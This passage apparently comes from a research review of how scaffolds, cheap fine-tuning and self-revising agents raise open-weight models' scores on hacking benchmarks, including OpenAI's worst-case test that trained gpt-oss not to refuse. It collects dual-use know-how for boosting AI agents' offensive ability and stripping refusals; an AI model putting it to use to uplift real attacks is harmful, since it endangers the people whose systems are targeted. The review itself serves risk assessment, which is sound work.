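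A summary gives the agent a fresh start, but it can carry old mistakes forward. Kang and colleagues found that 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 49% of MiMo's had at least one summary that declared a goal impossible, rather than recording that a particular approach had failed. A language model labelled the summaries, and two of the researchers rated 92% of its labels correct in a sample of 50. After restarting from a summary that declared a goal impossible, DeepSeek worked for an average of 66 turns before it next tried to stop, compared with 116 turns after other summaries. For MiMo, the averages were 81 and 109.

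Some of these judgments were wrong. In 43 cases, DeepSeek earned a flag after declaring it impossible, and MiMo did so in 18.

The harm these judgments did is harder to measure. DeepSeek runs that judged a flag impossible went on to earn it 10.6% of the time, while runs on the same task without such a judgment earned it 21.8% of the time. For MiMo, the figures were 13.7% and 28.7%. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because a run that earns a flag early has no reason to call it impossible later, so early successes all count towards the group without the judgment. The judgments may also be a symptom, since an agent that is getting nowhere is more likely both to decide that a goal is impossible and to fail. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that task difficulty or earlier progress could explain these associations.

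### Restarting the agent and doubting its judgments

Kang and colleagues tried to do better with a scaffold called SCoRe, which needs no further training of the model. It keeps the message that tells the agent to continue and adds two changes. First, the agent summarises and restarts as soon as a burst of stop replies appears, without waiting for the context to fill up. Second, the model records any claim that a goal is impossible as an unproven conclusion, separate from established facts. The summary keeps the details of failed attempts, so the agent still has a record of what it has tried.

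The comparison of scaffolds used the 21 easier tasks, with three runs per task. Coverage is the share of the 16 flags the agent captured across all three runs, and a task counts as fully covered if the agent achieves code execution.

| Scaffold | DeepSeek: flags per run | DeepSeek: coverage | MiMo: flags per run | MiMo: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stopping rule | 3.51 | 25.3% | 4.10 | 32.4% |
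| Continue with summaries | 5.95 | 49.1% | 6.38 | 53.3% |
| SCoRe | 6.65 | 51.8% | 7.62 | 67.0% |

Simply continuing with summaries accounts for about 24 of the 26.5 points that DeepSeek gained in coverage, and about 21 of the 34.6 that MiMo gained. SCoRe itself added the rest, about 2.5 points for DeepSeek and 14 for MiMo. Part of MiMo's gain comes from the scoring rule, since SCoRe achieved code execution on 5 of the 21 tasks with MiMo and on 2 with DeepSeek. Under the original stopping rule, neither model achieved code execution on any task.

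One DeepSeek run shows how SCoRe is supposed to work. The agent declared its remaining goals unattainable, but the next summary described them as goals it had not yet reached with the approaches it had tried. After the restart, the agent achieved code execution.

Kang and colleagues then removed each of SCoRe's two changes in turn. Their results for DeepSeek, in flags per run, fit into a small table:

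| When the agent restarts | Judgments kept as written | Judgments marked as unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the context is full | 5.95 | 5.32 |
| Also after a burst of stop replies | 6.14 | 6.65 |

Marking judgments as unproven helped only when combined with early restarts, and on its own it scored lower than ordinary summaries. If false claims of impossibility were the main thing holding the agents back, correcting them should have helped with or without early restarts. Early restarts alone added only about 0.2 flags. Scores varied by about three flags from task to task, so with 21 tasks some of these differences could be noise, although SCoRe beat each reduced version on most tasks. The experiment is better evidence that the combination helps than that either explanation of why agents stall is correct.

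Other ways of managing context did no better with DeepSeek. One scaffold erased the agent's history and kept only the task, a list of the flags it had earned and the exploit files that earned them. This agent averaged 5.17 flags, still well above the 3.51 for an agent that could stop at any time. Splitting the work into branches that reported back to a main thread gave an average of 5.89, and letting the agent decide when to compress its history gave 4.17.

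SCoRe's advantage also depends on a large context. When Kang and colleagues lowered the context limit from 850,000 tokens to 250,000, SCoRe averaged 5.49 flags and ordinary summaries averaged 5.68. At the lower limit, the context usually filled up before a burst of stop replies could trigger a restart, so the two scaffolds behaved almost identically. Both did worse than at the higher limit, perhaps because building a complicated exploit takes long, uninterrupted work.

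Letting agents run longer costs more. An average DeepSeek run cost $0.21 under the original rule, $3.36 with summaries and $2.82 with SCoRe, which saves money by keeping the context shorter and wasting fewer turns. A SCoRe run with MiMo cost $14.56. An attacker could buy 16 short DeepSeek runs for the price of one run with summaries. Pooling three short runs gave only about four flags, fewer than the 5.95 from a single long run, but Kang and colleagues did not try pooling 16, so it isn't certain that one long run is the best use of the money.

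The study covers two models and one kind of target. It includes a full comparison of methods on all 41 tasks only for DeepSeek, where SCoRe still led ordinary summaries, at 5.62 flags to 4.90. The closed model GPT-5.5 covered 58.6% of the same 21 tasks, less than MiMo with SCoRe, but the two results are not directly comparable because GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns.

### How do agents lose track of what they have found?

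An agent that keeps working can still forget what it has found. Peng and colleagues describe this problem in penetration testing, where testers break into a system with its owner's permission. A small early discovery may turn out to be essential much later, but by then it is buried in a long record of commands and results, or the scaffold has deleted it. The agent loses more of these discoveries as the attack gets longer, a decline researchers call "context rot".

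Deng and colleagues counted such failures in the 200 failed runs they read. Forgetting accounted for 18% of the failures, typically when an agent had found a password but no longer had it when it was needed. Another 16% came from committing too early to one line of attack. A poor balance between exploring and attacking accounted for 12%, including cases where agents kept gathering information and never used it. In another 12%, the agent completed separate stages but failed to connect them.

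A bigger context window doesn't fully solve the problem, because models use information less reliably when it sits in the middle of a long text, as *The Horizon Gap* notes. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 94% when the window was up to 40% full to 78% at 60% and 61% at 80%, so they start compressing the history at 40%. Kang and colleagues got better results by letting DeepSeek fill 85% of its window than by restarting it at 25%. The two findings come from different models and tasks, and 25% may have been too early. But they show that a scaffold's builder has to balance the risk that a long history confuses the model against the risk that a summary leaves out something it needs.

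*The Horizon Gap* cites work showing that general-purpose summaries tend to drop the details that later steps require. A summary can also fail outright. *T1* (2026), a study of training agents to work in a command-line terminal, describes one set of runs in which the space available for summaries did not match the length the scaffold requested, so 98.3% of the attempts to write a full summary failed. The agents continued with a short fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. The scores alone would have made the agent look weak, although the scaffold was at fault.

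Deng and colleagues' scaffold keeps a database, outside the conversation, of the machines, passwords and weaknesses the agent has found. It shows the model only the entries relevant to its current goal. This memory layer let their agent gain one more machine on the simulated company network.

Their planner also makes the scaffold less likely to give up permanently on a line of attack. It abandons one that still looks too difficult after three attempts, but reconsiders it if the agent later finds a password that might help. SCoRe's label for unproven conclusions similarly marks them as provisional. Deng and colleagues report that estimating difficulty in this way cut planning and memory failures from 58% to 27%, while failures caused by missing tools or knowledge stayed the same.

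They also argue that much of the older work on summaries will lose its value, because it made up for small context windows that newer models no longer have. Kang and colleagues' results only partly support this. Their models had million-token windows and still did much better when a scaffold made them continue and summarise. But the summaries were only part of that change, and the agent whose history the scaffold erased got most of the benefit without any summaries.

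### Separating planning from execution

Another way to protect an agent's plan is to keep the details of execution out of the context where the plan is made. Nordio and Lotto (2026) tried this in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, using two versions of Google's Gemma 4 small enough to run in less than 6 GB of memory. They split the work between two agents running on the same model. The Explorer chooses a strategy but never interacts with the target. It passes this to the Worker, which starts with an empty context, tries the strategy and sends back a report, which is all the Explorer sees of the attempt.

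The tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles from picoCTF, a competition for students. The Explorer tended to overcomplicate very simple puzzles, so Nordio and Lotto let a plain agent try each puzzle first and used the Explorer only if it gave up. The success rate rose from 23% to 39% with the larger model, E4B, and from 14% to 19% with the smaller one, E2B.

The two-agent design also gets more attempts at each puzzle, so the fair comparison is with a plain agent that simply tries again.

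| Method | E2B: solved | E2B: tokens | E4B: solved | E4B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, best of 2 | 20% | 4,799 | 31% | 5,262 |
| Plain agent, best of 3 | 22% | 7,136 | 35% | 7,941 |
| Plain agent, best of 4 | 23% | 9,400 | 38% | 10,875 |
| Plain agent, best of 5 | 25% | 11,815 | 41% | 13,473 |
| Plain agent, then Explorer | 19% | 8,031 | 39% | 8,653 |

For E2B, the Explorer wasted tokens, since two plain attempts did slightly better using 60% as many. For E4B, it did three percentage points better than plain retries would have done with the same number of tokens. Interpolating between the nearest figures suggests those retries would have solved about 36% of the puzzles. The three-point lead could easily be due to chance, because the published percentages imply only about 243 attempts.

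Nordio and Lotto designed this scaffold to keep long command records from confusing small models. But a plain attempt used only about 2,500 tokens on average, and a record that short is unlikely to cause much confusion. The Explorer may have helped mainly by suggesting a different approach after each failure. That would also explain why it needed the stronger model, since a new approach helps only an agent that can carry it out.

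As on ExploitBench, many of these failures happen because the agents decide to quit. Both agents have a tool for giving up. When the Worker uses it, the Explorer can still try another strategy, and the puzzle counts as failed only once the Explorer gives up too. Nordio and Lotto suspect that having this tool may make agents quit too soon on hard puzzles.

### When giving up is the right decision

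An agent with only one target has no other use for its budget if it gives up. An attacker with many targets has a harder choice, because time spent on a hopeless one is lost to the others. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) put 40 vulnerable web services on one system and left the agents to find them and work out which ones they could break into.

They built their scaffold on the assumption that the agents' first ideas would be wrong. It assigns each service to a chain of short-lived agents, and a supervisor tells each new agent what the previous ones tried and what to test next. Every agent reviews its own progress after using 50% and 80% of its budget, and can request more if the review is favourable. After three agents have failed, a separate critic can tell the next one to change direction. If several attempts find nothing of medium severity or higher, the scaffold marks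 the service as a dead end and moves on.

In one example, the first GPT-5.2 agent noticed a suspicious input field, and later agents used the record of failed attempts to refine their theory of the flaw until they had a working attack. But Rani and colleagues' main comparison varies the model and keeps these rules fixed, so it doesn't show how much the reviews, the critic or the dead-end rule contribute.

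| Model | Correct flags (of 40) | Wrong flags | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 2 | 315 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 | 0 | 116 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 0 | 230 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 | 114 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 346 |

The agents rarely claimed success falsely, and their main problem was leaving at least 29 of the 40 services unsolved. Working for more rounds did not reliably help. Qwen 3.5 worked for the most rounds and tied for the fewest correct flags, while Opus 4.5 found seven flags in about an eighth as many rounds. A scaffold that made every agent work as long as Qwen 3.5 would probably waste much of the extra effort.

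Rani and colleagues also set two longer challenges, with five flags in total, in which an agent had to break into a public service and then use it to reach a hidden one. The best models found two flags and the others found one, and none submitted a wrong flag. The agents usually managed the first break-in but seldom got through the later stages.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

Models also differ in how well they keep track of a long attack, even with help from the scaffold. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the security company Irregular tested two large open-weight models on short technical tasks and on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Irregular found that GLM-5.2's technical depth on the short tasks was close to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it solved none of the multi-stage attacks. It often completed the reconnaissance or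 an early break-in and then failed to build on it, whereas the three closed models were better at finishing attacks.

Kimi K3 got further, becoming the first open-weight model Irregular had seen complete one of these attacks, according to the company's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The attack required it to keep track of passwords and several systems through repeated setbacks. Irregular found that, over long sessions, K3 tracked the state of the attack more accurately than GLM-5.2, read tool output correctly more often and recovered better from failed approaches. Neither model solved anything in Irregular's hardest set, which requires original vulnerability research on real targets.

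Irregular's published accounts of this difference give no counts of recoveries or lost passwords for either model, so readers have to rely on the company's judgment of the runs. K3 is also a much larger model and did better at building exploits in government tests. A more skilled agent makes fewer mistakes and has more alternatives when an approach fails, so it would seem more coherent even if its memory were no better.

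Even so, Irregular's results make it somewhat more likely that GLM-5.2's unexplained stall at step 11 of The Last Ones, the range built by AISI, happened because the model lost track of what it was doing than because it lacked a skill. In both sets of tests, it kept up with closed models on short tasks and fell behind on long ones. If so, a scaffold with better memory might have taken it past step 11.

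## How much can an outsider improve an open-weight agent on a small budget?

Wei and colleagues showed in 2025 that an outsider with less than $36 of rented computing time can raise an open-weight agent's success rate on beginner hacking puzzles by more than 40%. The method that worked best searches harder on each puzzle. It is much better suited to attacking a program on the attacker's own computer than somebody else's live network.

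The Princeton-led team used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with a scaffold from New York University. The tasks came from InterCode CTF, a collection of 100 tasks from the student competition picoCTF. The team dropped 10 unsolvable tasks, used 54 for development and held back 36 for the final test. With up to 20 rounds of interaction per attempt, the original agent solved 58% of the held-back tasks on the first attempt. A relative gain of 40% brings that to 81%, or about eight more tasks.

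The budget was 8 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one H100, a data-centre chip, for eight hours. Wei and colleagues also ruled out help from stronger models or human experts. The agent could learn only from its own attempts and a checker that confirmed whether a flag was correct.

### Five ways to improve an agent

Wei and colleagues compared five methods:

- More attempts: the agent starts again from a clean copy of the task until one attempt succeeds.
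- Longer runs: the agent gets more rounds of interaction per attempt.
- Refined prompts: after a failure, the model reads the record and rewrites the opening instructions for its next attempt at the same task.
- Self-training: the team fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs from the development tasks.
- Refined workflow: the model proposes changes to its scaffold, such as a new way of planning, and the team keeps whichever version does best on the development tasks.

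| Method | Changes the weights? | Works on a stateful target? | What 8 GPU-hours buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | No | No | 33 attempts at each test task |
| Longer runs | No | Yes | More than enough, since gains stop at 40 rounds (2.5 GPU-hours) |
| Refined prompts | No | No | 15 attempts, each with new instructions |
| Self-training | Yes | Yes | One round of training, then up to 3 attempts |
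| Refined workflow | No | Yes | About 3 revisions |

Only self-training requires access to the model's weights, so the study mostly measures how much any determined user can improve an agent, even one built on a closed model.

Refined prompts gave the largest gain. They did better than plain retrying, even though the budget covered fewer than half as many attempts with them. But the headline 40% gain comes from comparing success within several attempts with success on the first. If all the tasks were equally hard, two independent attempts, each with a 58% chance of success, would succeed at least once 82% of the time, so much of the gain probably comes from retrying alone.

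On a stateful target, which keeps the effects of earlier attempts, an attacker can't use repeated attempts or prompt refinement, and this rules out the method that did best. Longer runs still help up to a point, although the agent can't undo a bad move. Self-training and workflow refinement are still possible, but they use most of a small budget before the attack begins. Self-training alone, including the final test, took 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours.

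The team improved the model by training it on just 33 successful runs. After five passes through them, the model did better on the held-back tasks than the original, however many attempts each was allowed. Ten passes raised its first-attempt score on the development tasks further, but its solutions became less varied, and it did worse when it had many attempts.

### What the old model and easy tasks leave uncertain

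Qwen2.5-Coder came out in 2024, and the agent built on it often got stuck repeating the same command. A newer model makes fewer such mistakes, so there is less for a small-budget fix to correct. It may also be better at working out why an attempt failed, which would make refined prompts more useful. The study can't show which effect is larger.

InterCode's puzzles are also easy, since they were written for high-school students. More attempts and longer runs also helped on the harder NYU and Cybench tasks, with diminishing returns, but the team's results for the other three methods come from InterCode. The test set has 36 tasks, so each is worth almost three percentage points. The published error margins account for random variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks, so a different set of 36 puzzles could give a noticeably different gain.

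### Agents that revise their own scaffolds

Newer models seem able to learn from their failures. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that rewrites parts of its scaffold while it works on a target. After a failed attempt, a model summarises the run, identifies what went wrong and scores how far the agent got. The system then edits the agent's strategy, its rules for using the command line, how it filters output or its library of techniques. It makes several different versions of the agent, continues from the most promising ones and stops when one succeeds or after 16 attempts.

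Fan and colleagues tested it with Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-235B on three benchmarks: the NYU puzzles, 33 penetration tests called AutoPenBench, and 40 real vulnerabilities called CVEBench. The agent attempted CVEBench both with and without a description of the flaw. The averages across the four models are:

| Test | Plain agent, 1 attempt | Plain agent, 16 attempts | CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts |
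|---|---|---|---|
| NYU puzzles | 19.3% | 25.7% | 38.1% |
| AutoPenBench | 32.4% | 44.7% | 65.9% |
| CVEBench, flaw described | 18.9% | 30.6% | 37.5% |
| CVEBench, flaw not described | 14.9% | 16.9% | 30.6% |

This comparison is stricter than the one behind the 40% figure because the plain agent also had 16 attempts. CyberEvolver's average solve rate was still 13.6 points higher. Going from 4 plain attempts to 16 added only 1.4 points, so the plain agent had little left to gain from retrying. CyberEvolver also used 17.5% fewer tokens, perhaps partly because it stops after a success, while the plain agent ran all 16 times.

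The plain agent was deliberately minimal, which left a lot of room for improvement. CyberEvolver also beat specialist hacking agents designed by people, by 14 points on average, but those agents had only 4 attempts each. Fan and colleagues argue that more attempts would hardly have helped, since the plain agent's scores had levelled off by then. That argument is reasonable for most of the tests, but less convincing for the version of CVEBench that describes the flaw to the agent, where the plain agent gained 3 to 5 points between 4 and 16 attempts.

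Kimi K2.5 did best on the NYU puzzles, solving 39.6% with 16 plain attempts and 54.7% with a self-revised scaffold. In the ten-model study of the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 59% and Gemini 3 Pro 52%. That would put the open-weight Kimi level with closed models a few months older, but the studies used different set-ups. CyberEvolver doesn't change the model's weights, so somebody could also run it on a closed model, which could affect the comparison.

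### Training on recorded runs

Several groups have changed the weights instead, usually by training a small model on records of successful hacking runs. Two studies from August 2025 share a lead author, a starting model (Alibaba's Qwen3-32B) and a scaffold, but their training data was collected in different ways.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) created training data without running any puzzles. One language model played the hacker while another, which could see a solution published by a competitor, imitated the computer's replies. This produced 9,464 simulated runs from 6,188 published solutions. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built 658 working puzzles and trained on only 486 real runs in which an agent had captured the flag.

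The next table shows the share of tasks solved on a single attempt. The scores for the closed models are from the CTF-Dojo paper.

| Model | InterCode (91 tasks) | NYU (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| After CTF-Dojo | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| After Cyber-Zero | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3% | 14.1% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
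| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.8% | 18.2% | 30.0% | 39.0% |

Training closed more than half of the gap to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The *Cyber-Zero* abstract describes the trained model as matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is somewhat overstated, since the trained model scored 33.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 37.2%. Small differences here are hard to interpret, though, because *Cyber-Zero* reports 43.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about four points more than the CTF-Dojo paper reports with the same scaffold. Anthropic had also released its Claude 4 models by then, so these Claude models were not the strongest closed models available.

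The example runs came from larger open-weight models. For CTF-Dojo, these were DeepSeek V3, which scored 30.3% on the same tests, and Qwen3-Coder, which scored 24.5%. The trained 32B model scored slightly higher than both. This is useful to someone who can't afford to run a very large model, but it doesn't show that the same training would raise the best open-weight model's score by ten points, because there would be no better open model to learn from.

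Training for CTF-Dojo was probably cheap. It likely took tens of GPU-hours, based on a rough calculation from the model's size and the maximum length of the runs. This estimate excludes the work of building the puzzles and collecting the runs.

CTF-Dojo's puzzles come from an archive run by Arizona State University, whose teaching platform also supplies the puzzles for CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond test. A model that outsiders trained on CTF-Dojo might therefore have already practised on some of the puzzles in this government evaluation.

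Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, added a second stage in which the model learned from trial and error. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 500 expert walkthroughs, then let it practise on InterCode with rewards for working commands and captured flags. It then solved 24.2% of AutoPenBench and 15.0% of Cybench. In the same paper, Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size without this training, solved at most 12.1% and 5.0% with three attempts per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15.2% and 15.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.3% and 10.0%. These percentages represent few tasks, as the 8-billion-parameter model solved only eight on AutoPenBench and six on Cybench.

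All three training studies are more than a year old, so their scores are not a ceiling on what outsiders can now do.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI had far more resources but found almost no gain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could before releasing the model in August 2025. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. OpenAI used its own reinforcement-learning system to train the model not to refuse, and then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles with a command line and a web browser.

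The trained model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts it 3 percentage points below o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. On five small cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. The paper implies that models solved some of the runs with hints, whereas the model card reports that none did.

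Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals added nothing. The browser helped the agent make progress only 4% of the time. Most of the remaining failures had little to do with hacking. The agent wasted time on slow commands, misused tools, guessed at answers or dropped promising approaches. The team wasn't surprised that training on hacking puzzles added little, because the model already had a lot of general training as an agent.

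### Why did outsiders gain more than OpenAI?

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, both before and after training, so its starting score already included most of the gain an outsider gets from retrying. This scoring can also hide an improvement in reliability, since an agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt already has a 98.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts.

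Scoring can't explain all of the improvement. Zhuo and colleagues gave their 14B model up to five attempts per task, and the trained version beat the untrained one at every number of attempts. On the NYU puzzles, the trained version solved 7.7% with one attempt, while the untrained version solved 3.0% with two.

The starting models differed too. Qwen3-32B solved only two of Cybench's 40 tasks before training, so a few hundred good examples could teach it a lot about working as an agent. OpenAI had already taught gpt-oss much of this. None of these experiments began with a model whose developer had deliberately weakened its hacking ability, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Outsiders might have more to regain with such a model.

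OpenAI used a simple scaffold. In other tests, better scaffolds have reduced the kinds of failure it recorded, especially giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues tried having the model propose several next actions and choose among them, but neither this nor the other extra methods they tried added more than four points. They did not try letting the agent revise its scaffold after each failure, which is how CyberEvolver gained 13.6 points over an agent with 16 attempts. Outside reviewers had asked OpenAI to use better scaffolding across all its evaluations. OpenAI declined because it expected little further gain, although it also acknowledges in its model card that more scaffolding could raise scores substantially.

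OpenAI wanted to release the model, and finding only a small gain supported that decision. Still, its researchers' explanation is plausible, and anyone can now repeat the experiment on the public weights. The result is good evidence that more puzzle training did little for this model in a plain scaffold, but much weaker evidence about the worst an attacker could do, which the test was meant to estimate.

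### Does the improvement carry over to new targets?

Only some of these gains carry over to tasks other than the one the agent was working on. To measure those, an evaluator can freeze the improved agent and compare it with the original on tasks it has never seen, giving each agent one attempt per task.

More attempts and refined prompts would show no gain on this test, because each new task starts from the original agent, without anything the model learned on the last puzzle. Self-training did pass a version of the test, but the test puzzles came from the same student competition as the training puzzles. CTF-Dojo's 9.9-point gain is stronger evidence, because the researchers removed known overlaps with the test puzzles and the gain appeared on all three benchmarks. Pentest-R1 was also trained on one benchmark and did well on two others.

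Skills gained through fine-tuning do not always transfer, even between technical fields. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to fix software bugs. It solved 12.7% of the hacking tasks, compared with 23.2% for a general-purpose model of the same size and family.

CyberEvolver's gains could be of either kind. Fan and colleagues revised the scaffold separately for each target and did not test the revised versions on new targets. They also tested a rival method, ACE, which keeps one set of written lessons for all targets. Across 16 combinations of model and test, ACE averaged about two points less than the plain agent when both had four attempts. With Kimi K2.5 on the NYU puzzles, keeping separate lessons for each target raised ACE's score from 34.4% to 43.2%, but this version also had 16 attempts instead of four. Hacking targets may differ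 too much for general written advice to help much.

An attacker pays only once for an improvement that transfers to new targets, but pays for search on every target. Search can still be better value when it costs little and the target resets. Wei and colleagues spent less than $36 on 36 tasks, an average of under a dollar each. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that criminals who attack thousands of systems for money can profit even with a low success rate if each attempt costs little.

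An attacker normally can't do that kind of search on a live network, but Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker can study a target in advance and build a copy to practise on. The agent could then fail any number of times on the copy and use what it had learned in a single attempt on the real network. How much of the gain would carry over depends on how closely the copy matches the real network, and a capture-the-flag benchmark can't measure that because its practice copy and its target are identical.

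## Do community-built scaffolds close the gap with closed models?

An open-weight model with a community-built scaffold can outperform a closed model without that scaffold. This is limited evidence that scaffolds close the gap, because researchers have seldom tested the closed model with the same scaffold. On short puzzles and on finding flaws in source code, open-weight agents with good scaffolds come close to closed models released a few months earlier. The strongest closed models are still clearly better at building difficult exploits.

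Community-built scaffolds fall into four main families. Penetration-testing assistants help a professional through an authorised break-in, or carry it out themselves. Capture-the-flag (CTF) agents solve security puzzles by finding a hidden flag. Multi-agent frameworks divide a job among several agents with different roles. General coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, are built to write and repair software, but they can hack because hacking is also largely writing code and running commands. The families overlap, and some frameworks are narrower. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* puts systems that handle only one attack scenario in a separate category. These systems replace general reasoning with tools and knowledge made for that scenario.

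Anthropic and OpenAI, rather than the community, built Claude Code and Codex, but outsiders can run other companies' models in them. All five Chinese models that attempted the SWE-Test tasks did better in Claude Code than in the open alternative, so the best scaffold for an open-weight model may come from a closed model's developer.

### Purpose-built designs and a general coding agent

Purpose-built scaffolds have had trouble beating general coding agents. Bouchari and colleagues, who found that Claude Code solved 19 of 30 web puzzles, built their own scaffold in three stages. They started with a single agent, then added an evaluator that scores each action before the agent takes it and can ask for a better one. Finally, they added a planner that explores the target and writes a plan for the other two to follow.

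| Scaffold | Model | Solved at least once (of 30) | Solved in all three runs | Average solved per run | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | GPT-4.1 | 9 | – | – | $1.43 |
| Single agent | GPT-5 | 19 | 12 | 15.0 | $0.90 |
| + evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 | 14 | 16.7 | $0.64 |
| + planner | GPT-5 | 19 | 16 | 17.7 | $0.59 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | 19 (one run only) | – | 19.0 | $1.26 |

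The tie at 19 slightly overstates how well the purpose-built designs did, because they had three runs at each puzzle and Claude Code had one. On a single run, the best of them averaged 17.7. The difference from Claude Code's 19 is small enough to be luck, and some of it may be due to the model, since Claude Code was running on Opus 4.5.

The evaluator and planner made the agent solve puzzles more consistently and for about a third less money, but they didn't raise the number it could solve at least once. Switching the single agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 more than doubled that number. In this study, then, the scaffold mostly made the agent more reliable within a limit set mostly by the model.

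Part of the limit came from the agents' lack of a web browser, which three of the puzzles need to display a page. The planner recognised the flaw in all three, but the agent could never exploit it. Neither the planner nor Claude Code recognised the flaw in seven other puzzles. A browser would probably have helped every agent in the study with the first three puzzles, but none of them with these seven.

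Bouchari and colleagues tested no open-weight models, so their results don't measure the gap between open and closed models. But the results give a reason to doubt that a specialised scaffold works much better than a good general one. The agents they tested also fell well short of the near-human success rates reported in some earlier work, including work by XBOW, the company that wrote the puzzles. Those earlier reports didn't include the material others would need to check their claims.

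### Combining several scaffolds

If scaffolds succeed on different tasks, a user could run several and keep whatever works. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* on 33 of the Cybench puzzles, using the same model with each scaffold. Most of these researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the model (alias2-mini), two of the scaffolds (CAI and GCAI) and the system that combines them.

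| Set-up | Solved (of 33) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| Four scaffolds in parallel, no sharing | 17 | $7,322 |
| Four scaffolds in parallel, sharing findings | 19 | $5,480 |

The combined runs used every scaffold except Mistral Vibe. When the four scaffolds shared findings through a common folder, they solved four more puzzles than Claude Code at about the same cost.

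Alias Robotics' own CAI came last, which does not flatter the company, although CAI stops after $10 or 100 turns and so had less room to work than the others. But Alias Robotics now has an interest in the combined system, and there is less evidence for that system than the headline suggests.

The four scaffolds solved 17 different puzzles between them when they ran separately. GCAI alone solved two of these, and Claude Code and Codex each solved all of the other 15. Alias Robotics had developed GCAI by having a model rewrite it repeatedly and keeping the versions that did better on Cybench training tasks, so its two extra solves may be partly due to that tuning.

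Three complete Codex runs would have cost about $5,140, slightly less than the combined system. The extra runs might have solved some of the same additional puzzles, since repeated attempts usually solve more. Scaffolds that shared findings solved only two more puzzles than the same scaffolds run in parallel without sharing, though they also cost less.

### How much of the gap does a scaffold close?

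Claims that a scaffold "closes the gap" usually rest on a simple calculation. Let O₀ and O₁ be the open model's scores before and after it gets the new scaffold, and K₀ the closed model's score with its original scaffold. Then

apparent closure = (O₁ − O₀) / (K₀ − O₀).

The calculation leaves out K₁, the closed model's score with the new scaffold. The remaining gap is K₁ − O₁. If the open model scores 40%, the closed model scores 60%, and the scaffold adds 20 points to both, the apparent closure is 100% even though the closed model is still 20 points ahead.

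Kang and colleagues raised the coverage of two open-weight models on 21 ExploitBench tasks by making them continue after they tried to stop and by managing their context. MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 32.4% to 67.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 25.3% to 51.8%. Using the benchmark's published results, they calculated coverage of 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 91.1% for Mythos Preview on the same tasks. MiMo started 26.2 points behind GPT-5.5 and gained 34.6, so it apparently closed 132% of the gap (34.6 / 26.2).

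| Open-weight model | Gain in points | Closure of gap to GPT-5.5 | Closure of gap to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 34.6 | 132% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.5 | 80% | 40% |

A figure above 100% means that MiMo overtook GPT-5.5. MiMo leads by 8.4 points, but it had up to 2,000 turns per run, compared with 300 for GPT-5.5. Nobody has published a test of whether GPT-5.5 would regain the lead with the longer budget and the new scaffold.

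The starting gap is also too large. The closed models' scores come from runs in which the scaffold told them to continue whenever they stopped, while the open models' starting scores come from runs that ended at the first stop. Some of MiMo's 34.6 points therefore came from help that GPT-5.5 already had. This makes the percentage of the gap closed hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the gap between final scores, which is the more useful number.

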